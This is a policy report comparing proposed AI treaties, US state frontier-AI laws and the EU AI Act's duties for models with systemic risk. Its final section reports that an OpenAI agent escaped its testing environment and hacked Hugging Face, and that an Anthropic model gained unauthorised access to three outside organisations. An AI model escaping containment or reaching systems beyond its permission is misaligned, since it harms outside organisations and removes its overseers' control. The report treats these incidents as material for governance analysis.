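- They start level. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, and a country that is behind may see a freeze as a way to keep it there.
- Each state acts as one person, though private companies make many of the decisions.
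- Inspectors never accuse an honest state. If they did so with probability *q*, and both states then raced, restraint would be worth only 3 − *q*, and *p* would have to exceed (1 + *q*)/2.
- They always catch a cheat in time. If they catch it after it has gained a decisive lead, the punishment of "both race" means little.
- Only the racer pays for losing control. In reality the state that held back could suffer just as much from the other's mistake.

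A more modest reply to the argument from rivalry comes from University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), which argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety whether or not it trusts China or slows down. That fits what the two governments have agreed. Neither country loses its place in the race by setting up an incident channel or exchanging testing methods, so rivalry is a much better explanation for the absence of limits than for the absence of any agreement.

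### What inspectors could check

UN Today, a magazine about the United Nations, argued in July 2026 that a comprehensive treaty is unrealistic because verification is "close to impossible" for a technology so hard to define, measure and monitor. That is too pessimistic about verifying hardware, but roughly right for much of the rest of the technology.

Chips are the easiest place for a treaty to start. Only a few companies make the advanced chips that frontier training needs, so a treaty body could register each chip at the factory and track it to its buyer. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants an international regime that controls where the chips go, licenses the data centres that train models, and monitors who is training very capable ones, according to CyberScoop. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity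 and cooling, and a government can look for them by satellite without asking permission.

Training runs are harder to verify, because an inspector outside a data centre can see that it is busy but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing and a way to confirm that the records were genuine. Developers might fear that inspectors would also learn their trade secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that the United States rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. It also predicts that countries will accept more openness if they think the danger is greater.

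Inspectors could also check how a company works. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. This would spare auditors from having to decide whether a model is safe. If a treaty required certain tests before release, an auditor could ask for the results, compare them with the company's internal logs, and interview the people who ran the tests. But a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model, and the audits would miss undeclared projects.

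Some things may remain impossible to verify. Researchers can carry a better training method from one country to another in their heads, and a stolen copy of a model's weights fits on a few storage drives. No test can yet show that a model has no dangerous capabilities. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a draft treaty from a research institute in California, would restrict some AI research as well as training, and would require each signatory to take domestic measures that let others verify its compliance. Restricting research would close a real loophole, but governments would have to monitor their own scientists and then convince a rival that they had done it properly.

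Nuclear negotiators faced similar problems. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes from their experience that experts should prepare the technical work before politicians want it. Otherwise, a government might suddenly want a treaty when nobody knows how to verify compliance with it.

### No agreed definition or threshold

A treaty has to state which models it covers. The two governments that matter most have so far agreed on a name, and now call AI in general "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that term for a system that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. If a treaty used the term without defining it, it could be read as covering every chatbot or no existing system.

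Most proposals use training compute instead, but their thresholds differ. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, S. Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge and a group led by Robert Trager chose figures in between.

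These differences determine whether anyone could enforce the treaty. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Dividing each threshold by the number of operations one chip performs in 100 days gives the number of chips a developer would need to reach it in that time.

| Threshold (operations) | Who uses or proposes it | Chips needed for 100 days |
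|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | Less than 1 |
| 10^23 | Bilge | About 30 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | About 300 |
| 10^25 | PauseAI, EU AI Act | About 3,000 |
| 10^26 | California, New York | About 30,000 |

With a limit of 10^21 operations, one chip running for a month would break it, and inspectors would have to search university basements. With a limit of 10^26, they could concentrate on a small number of very large sites. The higher limit is much easier to verify but would miss more models.

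Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Developers can improve a model after the main training run too, and experts disagree about whether to count that work. Scholefield and colleagues found problems with each alternative they examined. For example, nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data, and capabilities are hard to predict before a model exists.

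Even so, the difficulty of setting a compute threshold is one of the weaker explanations for the lack of a treaty. The EU, California and New York have each set one. The threshold only has to serve as a first filter for models worth examining. If the United States and China wanted a treaty, they could borrow one of these numbers and agree to revise it.

### Speed

The Council of Europe took about five years to produce its AI convention. UN Today adds that rules written today will need rebuilding within years, and that UN negotiations require consensus among states with competing interests. Governments may doubt that a treaty is worth starting if developers can build several generations of models before it is written.

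A treaty could establish the institutions and leave the compute thresholds to be changed later. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviewing thresholds as often as every couple of months. But a body that can change the limits quickly can also change them in ways a member never agreed to, and governments that want to protect a national industry will be wary of ratifying such a treaty.

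UN Today favors a gradual approach in which the major powers align their risk categories and evaluation standards and share incident reports. Similarly, Balakrishnan told the UN in September that it was too late to call for a halt, but he still wanted new institutions to set safeguards. The pace of AI development is a good reason to avoid a long, detailed treaty, but it doesn't justify having no treaty at all.

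### The money at stake

Frontier developers have invested heavily, expecting to keep building better models. A limit on training would reduce the value of that investment, and their home governments would lose some of the tax revenue, jobs and influence it brings. Balakrishnan said a halt was no longer realistic because of the "huge financial incentives" for these companies and superpower rivalry.

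However, a company that fears falling behind its competitors has a reason to prefer a limit that binds them all. Several leaders of AI companies publicly called for more safety in September. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats those warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Financial interests probably explain why developers resist rules that apply in only one country. They explain less about developers' attitude to worldwide rules, although even a worldwide cap would hurt companies that have already signed long contracts for computing power.

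### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer, and many of them have reason to suspect that a treaty would protect the lead of the countries that do. Under a limit on new training, today's leaders could keep their powerful models after everyone else had promised not to build any. Balakrishnan argued that a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those that lack leading models, wealth or military power.

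Scharre's proposal includes a bargain to meet this objection. Countries that joined would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful uses such as scientific research, while the regime would block uses such as making biological weapons. The international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons already offer members technical help on similar terms. The bargain's appeal depends on who controls the access. A country that relies on an American company's model can lose access overnight, as non-US users of two Anthropic models did in June when the US government restricted those models.

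This distrust would matter a lot in a UN negotiation, but it does little to explain why the United States and China have no agreement with each other, since they could sign one on their own. Other countries would eventually have to join, because a developer could otherwise move its training to a country outside the agreement.

### A treaty triggered by a compute threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, which is meant to address several of these problems. Below an agreed compute threshold, developers could carry on as before. Above it, they would need rigorous oversight, including audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

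Other proposals in their review go further. Bilge proposes reserving training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and banning it entirely above 2.5 × 10^25. The three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 in May 2026 would already exceed the ban threshold more than fourfold. The Oxford study seriously considers a related idea, an international monopoly over the most advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but require countries to give up some sovereignty. The study concludes that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

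The conditional treaty is easier to accept than a ban because it stops nobody in advance. It also leaves the decision to people who can examine the actual model. Its weakness is that current tests may not give them a reliable answer. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can significantly change the result.

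A treaty would have to settle who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and recommends tests strong enough to persuade the public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. With today's methods, requiring proof of safety could stop almost every frontier model, while requiring proof of danger might stop very few.

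The proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues published in March 2025, also requires the United States and China to let an international network halt their own companies' work. Neither government agreed to anything close to that in 2026.

### What existing international law offers

Some of countries' existing international obligations already apply to AI. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held, in the Corfu Channel case, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If an American model escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals in another country, and the US government had known of the danger and done nothing, that country could argue that the United States had breached this duty. The Biological Weapons Convention also forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so a government that knowingly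 let a company sell such help could be in breach.

These rules already bind the United States and China, which is a great advantage, but they mostly work after something has gone wrong. The injured country would have to show what the other government knew, which is difficult when developers keep their test results private. It would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Existing law gives a government a reason to supervise its frontier developers, but gives its rivals no way to check that it has.

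## Voluntary promises and laws that make developers keep their own safety plans

Without a treaty, frontier developers have worked mostly under safety rules they wrote themselves. They first promised governments that they would write such rules. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws that make parts of that promise binding but let developers decide most of what the rules say.

### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

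At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed that the companies building it had a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, but the declaration placed no obligation on those companies.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, but the promise to hold a model back still goes further than anything in the three state laws.

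Many companies did publish frameworks, but it is less clear that they lived up to the rest. CSIS cites three scorecards:

- The Seoul Commitment Tracker, from a watchdog group called the Midas Project, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.
- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.
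- SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave the best of them 34%.

Only the tracker measures whether companies kept the Seoul promises. The other two use the graders' own standards. A company that tested thoroughly but published little would probably do badly on all three, so the scores are better evidence of too little disclosure than of broken promises.

The evidence from 2026 on whether developers keep their voluntary promises is mixed. CSIS considers Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from general release consistent with the Seoul promise. The press has reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings, but those reports do not show that the company crossed a threshold in its own framework.

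### How a safety framework works

A safety framework connects test results to decisions about a model. Most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. It tests each new model for that capability.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or if the tests cannot rule this out, the developer adds safeguards. These might be filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights.
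4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the model to go on sale.

A developer picks the threshold at which its framework requires safeguards, and usually picks the test as well. Suppose it asks two groups of novices to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure, and only one group can use the model. In the group without the model, 10% succeed, and in the group with it, 30% do. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the model needs safeguards. If the threshold is a quadrupling, the rate would have to reach 40%, so the developer could release the same model without any safeguards.

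The developer can also change the framework later. It may have a good reason, such as a test that has become too easy or a safeguard that has turned out not to work, but it may also want to catch up with a competitor. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first, using its own judgment, that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

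### Which developers the state laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, became the model for the other two laws. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

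Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. A developer counts as large based on its revenue, not its funding, so a start-up that had raised $5 billion but sold very little would not need a framework, however capable its model.

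Outsiders can't easily tell which companies are covered. CSIS counted three models above the compute threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concluded that SB 53 would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. New York and Illinois will make this clearer, because both require large frontier developers to file a statement with the state and will publish a list of those that have filed.

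### What developers must publish and follow

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

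SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't specify what the approach should be, so a developer could meet the requirement on outside testers by explaining that it uses none.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

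The words "comply with" make the plan binding. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to publish its framework or departs from it. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and ten topics. One difference is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the topics, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more.

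Illinois passed SB 315 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write and follow a framework begins a year later under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
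| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Developer must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year, from 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | For safety staff | None | For safety staff |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

### Whistleblowers and auditors

A state can enforce a developer's plan only if it learns that the developer has broken it. Much of the evidence will be inside the company, in test logs and internal messages, so the laws depend heavily on employees and auditors.

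California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

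These protections are strong but cover few people. An engineer who builds data centres and sees a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed has similar protections, also only for safety staff. RAISE has none, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protections cost little and give early warning of problems.

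*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. It must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published and anything else the audit reasonably requires. It may, however, insist that the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes.

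The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

This should make it much harder to hide a broken promise. But the auditor checks only whether the developer followed the law's framework and disclosure rules. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. The developer also chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even state officials who ask for the report may receive a redacted copy.

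CSIS is concerned instead that obligations and possible penalties for evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing this work. The threat of fines is a weak objection to the Illinois law, because its penalty section mentions only large frontier developers. But the law's obligations could still discourage a small research group that doesn't have an auditing firm's staff.

### Where the nine texts agree and differ

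Outside audits are one of the main points on which the nine texts in the CSIS comparison disagree. All nine share four measures, and all but Anthropic's own proposal also include security measures. Outside evaluation has been much less widely accepted. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York also dropped it. The EU's code of practice includes it, but exempts models similar to one already considered safe and developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

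The texts also differ on which harms they cover. The US bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The EU can also designate individual models below its compute threshold.

CSIS traces the agreement to the same companies, researchers and campaign groups taking part in several of the negotiations, so it does not amount to nine independent judgements that these measures work. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California report that preceded SB 53 and the EU code. CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

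It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", meaning that once California had a law the industry could accept, bills elsewhere became more like it. New York is the clearest example.

### How New York rewrote RAISE before it took effect

The New York legislature passed RAISE in June 2025. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) reported that this version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An earlier Senate draft had the same ban and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. It would also have required annual audits, protected employees and contractors who raised concerns, and made developers keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

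Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She said in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that legislators introduced the changes in January and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

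The changes repealed the whole 2025 article, including its ban on deployment, and replaced it with one close to SB 53. The closest remaining language to the ban is in the opening findings, where the legislature says that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care. A finding like this may help a court interpret the law, but it doesn't create a duty.

Hochul had a point that the ban wasn't specific enough, because developers would have had to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable, with few precedents to guide them. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, and legislators could have kept the ban and added factors for courts to weigh. Instead, they removed the only provision that would have held developers to a standard based on how dangerous their models were.

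### Two developers, one strict and one lax

A hypothetical example shows what difference that makes. Two developers both exceed the compute and revenue thresholds, and each has trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Under its strict framework, Alder promises not to release such a model until its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous help and an outside laboratory has confirmed the figure. A competitor then launches a similar product, and Alder releases its model early, without the outside check and with safeguards that stop 95% of attempts.

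Birch has a weak framework. It addresses all ten topics but requires special safeguards only if a model can design and produce a weapon with no human help. For less capable models, a manager must read the test results and record a decision. Birch runs its tests, the manager signs a memo, and the company releases the model with safeguards that stop 40% of attempts.

Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, Alder's model would answer 50 and Birch's would answer 600.

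| Law | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| California, now | Breaks it | Complies |
| New York, from 2027 | Breaks it | Complies, if its plan is detailed enough |
| Illinois, during 2027 | Unclear | Complies |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Breaks it | Complies |
| New York's 2025 version, never in effect | Probably breaks it | Probably breaks it |

Alder breaks California's law if it doesn't follow its own framework. Claiming that it did would likely be a second violation. Birch complies as long as it publishes its framework and describes its tests truthfully. It would have to summarise the results, but it could redact details that might help an attacker.

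The result is the same under New York's law, except that the words "in detail" give the state slightly stronger grounds to challenge a vague plan. Birch could respond by describing the same weak thresholds at greater length. The state could require Birch to disclose more, but the law gives it no clear power to set a limit on risk.

It is unclear how Illinois law would apply during 2027, because the duty to follow a framework starts in 2028 but the penalty for breaking one has no separate start date. From 2028, the auditor would have to describe Alder's conduct if it amounted to a material deviation, and could find that Birch had substantially complied.

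The answer for Birch would have been different under the 2025 version of RAISE, because a court would have asked whether releasing a model that answers 600 of those 1,000 requests created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Birch's own plan would have been a poor defence. Alder might have argued that stopping 95% was reasonable, but would still have had trouble showing that it had implemented its protocol.

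Just Security criticises the California and New York laws because neither lets regulators halt a deployment or require substantive mitigations. The example of Alder and Birch suggests another problem: a developer takes on more legal risk by promising more. A cautious lawyer would tell Alder to replace "99%" with "appropriate safeguards". Publicity encourages stronger promises, since customers, employees and journalists can compare the two frameworks and ask Birch why its threshold is so high. How well that works depends on whether they read the documents and can take their business or labour elsewhere.

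Alder could also have changed its plan before the release. All three laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so Alder could have lowered its figure to 95% on Monday, released the model on Tuesday, and published both a few weeks later. A framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, and a developer could use that description to commit to a month's public notice before weakening the framework. The state could then enforce the notice period, but none of the three laws requires one.

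## Laws that require developers to assess and reduce risk

The EU AI Act is the strongest example of a binding safety duty for frontier developers. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce the models' risks, regardless of where the companies are based or what they have voluntarily promised. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them.

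### Which models the EU rules cover

The Act reserves its strictest duties for models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to figures CSIS reported for May 2026, about 18 models exceeded that threshold.

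A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk if its model used a lot of compute but turned out weak, though it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. As training methods improve, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

*Article 52*, in the same official edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute before a large training run, the two weeks can start long before the model is finished. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk once it finds out. It must also publish a list of these models.

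### The duties in Article 55

Once a model is in this group, its developer has four duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text.

The first duty is to evaluate the model with tools "reflecting the state of the art". The developer must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous, and document the results. CSIS notes that the Act does not require the developer to use outside testers.

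The second and most important duty is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that may come from developing, releasing or using the model. This goes beyond California's law because the developer has to reduce the risk as well as follow its own plan.

The third duty is to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The fourth is to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that left a model's weights on a poorly protected server could breach this duty even if nobody stole them.

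### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 takes up less than a page and doesn't explain how to do any of this. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Two of its chapters cover documentation and copyright. The third, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is for developers of models with systemic risk. In outline, it asks them to:

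1. Write a safety framework and give the AI Office a copy.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.
3. Analyse each risk using tests of the model and other evidence.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set in advance and leaving a safety margin.
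5. Add safeguards and security, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model that explains the results and justifies the decision to release it.

The law firm Kennedys says that the framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market, and that developers should complete a full risk assessment before release.

The fifth step resembles the companies' promise in Seoul to hold back models that were too risky, except that developers must now give their reasoning to a public body. Birch, the hypothetical developer with the weak framework, would have to explain to the AI Office why it considered a model that answers 600 of 1,000 dangerous requests acceptable.

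### Who signed, and what signing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article.

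A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could use its own tests and thresholds for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they were adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

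Signing the Code of Practice makes it easier for a developer to show that it meets Article 55. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission offered signatories "streamlined compliance". A signatory can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it complies, and both sides know roughly what the answer should contain.

Even if a company signs and follows the Code, the Commission could in principle find that it failed to reduce a risk enough. The EU stated in the preamble to its 2026 amendments that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". An official European standard would give developers more protection, because the law would presume that a company following it had complied with the parts of Article 55 that the standard covered.

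### What the 2026 amendments delayed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices moved to August 2028.

The EU delayed much of the AI Act, but the amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55, which deal with frontier models. The terms "high-risk" and "systemic risk" are easy to confuse. A system that sorts job applications can be "high-risk" even if it is far less advanced than a frontier model, which has systemic risk whether or not anyone uses it for hiring.

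The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. It now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion. This change removed one way of imposing the Code's contents on companies that had refused to sign.

An older delay matters more for models released before 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring these models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The delay covers all three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations. Its effect will shrink quickly, since developers replace their models often and new ones get no grace period.

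### How demanding the duty is

Neither Article 55 nor the Code gives a numerical limit for remaining risk, so a developer following the Code sets its own criteria and decides whether its model meets them.

There are reasons to leave the level open. Nobody can yet measure the probability that a model will help cause a pandemic, so regulators could not check whether a developer had met a legal limit of, say, one in a million. The Code describes finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge". A requirement to use the state of the art also becomes stricter as safety methods improve, without a new law. If most developers learn to block 95% of dangerous requests, a company that blocks 40% will find it harder to call its safeguards adequate.

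That makes Article 55 stricter than the American state laws, though how much stricter depends on the Commission. Birch might argue that the remaining risk was small because novices would still struggle to obtain the materials for a weapon. The AI Office could disagree. Developers have only a rough idea of where the limit is until the Office decides and the EU's courts review its decision.

Critics also doubt that the AI Office can check what developers tell it. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the letter argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about, for instance, compute use and test results. If a developer reports that its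 model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, the presumption doesn't apply, and an outsider would struggle to show that the true figure was twice as high.

The Commission says the law is sufficient. In September, reporters asked it about a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. A spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more political support, money and expertise.

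The Commission's reply makes a good case that the EU has powers, but the open letter's signatories already accept this. They want someone to be able to tell when a developer's figures are wrong, and the reply doesn't address that.

### Does the Act cover a model before release?

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information. But Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argued the Act did not apply to testing because of its research exemption.

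Their argument starts with the Act's scope, which covers companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing before release.

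*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes from these provisions that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, an unreleased model can't have systemic risk in the legal sense, however dangerous it is, because the law doesn't count it as a general-purpose model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

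The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", meaning the model's. Several parts of the Act support this:

- Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the test, which can happen during training.
- Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
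- Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, deals with a company that builds a model into its own AI system. The law can treat that as placing the model on the market. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. It is hard to describe a model's accidental escape from a simulated environment that way, so this exclusion probably doesn't settle whether the Act applies when the model breaks into a real company's computers.

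The two readings agree about some models and disagree about others.

| Model | If duties begin at release | If duties begin with training |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU, and the company runs more tests on it | Covered | Covered |
| In testing, and released in the EU later | Covered only from release | Covered throughout |
| Never released, and used only inside the company | Not covered | Arguably covered |

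The Commission has a good case that duties apply before release when a company intends to release a model in the EU. A developer can't properly assess the risks of development if it waits until development is over, and a duty to notify during training would make little sense if no other duties applied until release.

Its case is weaker for a model that stays inside the company. Recital 97 is part of the Act's preamble, which can't override the Act's definitions. The recital also concerns models built into systems that someone supplies or puts into service, and the Act defines putting a system into service by reference to use in the EU. A model that only engineers in California can use may fall outside both the recital and the definition, though no court has yet ruled on any of these points.

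Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the AI Office check whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and their frameworks should cover models in development, so neither can easily argue that an internal test was outside the AI Office's remit. But the Code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act. If a court decided that Article 55 did not apply to unreleased models, a company that broke the Code while testing one would not have broken Article 55.

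Pandit also saw a practical problem with the AI Office's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, since a company can answer that it has already shut the model down and is using another. Withdrawal is even less useful for a model that was never for sale. An order to keep models off the internet during tests until the company has fixed the problem might work better, and Pandit wants regulators to clarify whether they could require this.

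Gori raised a related issue under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for defective products. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A developer could use this defense for almost any escaped model, so the question would be whether the developer must also show what it did to prevent the escape.

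### South Korea's AI Basic Act

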